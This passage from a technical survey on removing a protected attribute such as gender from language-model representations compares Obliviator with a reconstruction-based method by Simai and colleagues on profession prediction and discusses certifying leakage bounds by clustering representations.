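Reducing attackers' accuracy to 55% lowered task performance by less than one point when T and Y were not associated, but by more than 14 points when the association was strongest. Akbari and colleagues attribute this difference to biased estimates of dependence from a skewed sample. But even an exact penalty would have to remove sentiment information from such data, because overall independence from T conflicts with the task whenever T and Y are associated.

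### Reconstruction with the attribute supplied

Obliviator uses kernel similarity both to remove T and to preserve everything else. Simai and colleagues argue that kernel similarity is poorly suited to preservation. Unlike mutual information, it changes when an encoder rearranges Z with a one-to-one map, so maximising it can favour a convenient arrangement of Z over a more informative one.

Their method, from October 2026, keeps a kernel penalty for removing T but preserves the rest by reconstruction. As in the method of Moyer and colleagues, the decoder receives both Z and T. If it reconstructs X perfectly and Z is independent of T, then

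I(Z;X) = I(Z;T) + I(Z;X|T) = 0 + H(X|T)

This is the earlier limit on what a perfectly erased representation can keep. Simai and colleagues call such a representation perfectly guarded against nonlinear attackers.

The theorem is weaker than this name suggests, because it assumes that Z is independent of T and concludes only that nothing else has been lost. It also assumes that X consists of T and other content independent of T, which fails if, for example, gender and profession are associated. Simai and colleagues say they don't prove that training reaches these conditions, and report that small departures from independence reduced performance only slightly in a simulation.

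The practical results are stronger than the theory. The task was to predict one of 28 professions from biographies, and T was gender, for which a constant guess scores 53.7%. The table compares the method with Obliviator at similar levels of leakage. All figures are approximate, and the ranges cover versions of Obliviator with and without task labels.

| Language model that encoded the text | Attackers' accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
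|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56% to 61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56% to 65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 76% | 50% to 70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 81% | 66% to 74% |

The new method kept more task accuracy in every case, even though it used no profession labels. But in the LLaMA comparison, removal was far from complete. Predicting gender with 63% accuracy requires at least 0.03 nats of information about it, compared with about 0.005 for 56%.

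### Certifying a representation after removal

A developer can still get a certificate for a neural representation by rounding it to a finite set of values. The procedure of Jovanović and colleagues accepts any encoder with a finite number of outputs, however the developer trained it. The developer clusters the finished representations using the training data, releases only each person's cluster number, and counts how many new people from each group fall in each cluster.

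Jovanović and colleagues tried this with clusters of the raw inputs. The procedure worked, but the certificates were much worse than FARE's because the clustering ignored T. Clustering a representation that has already lost most of its information about T might give better certificates, but Jovanović and colleagues didn't test this.

Certifying a limit on every attacker's accuracy takes far more people than testing a single attacker. Suppose there are ten equal clusters, the groups are equally large and the clusters reveal nothing about T. Ignoring the allowance for group sizes, certifying that no attacker exceeds 55% takes about 8,500 people, and certifying 52% takes about 52,000. A test of a single attacker can detect the same accuracies with 620 and 3,900 people. Rounding also limits the uses of the representation, because ten clusters can carry at most ln 10, or 2.3, nats of information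 about anything.

In return, the counts limit how much the cluster number reveals about each person, as well as how much it reveals on average. If the upper limit on each group's share is at most 52% in every cluster, nobody who sees only the cluster number can be more than 52% sure of anyone's group. The mutual information is then at most ln 2 − h(0.52), or 0.0008 nats.
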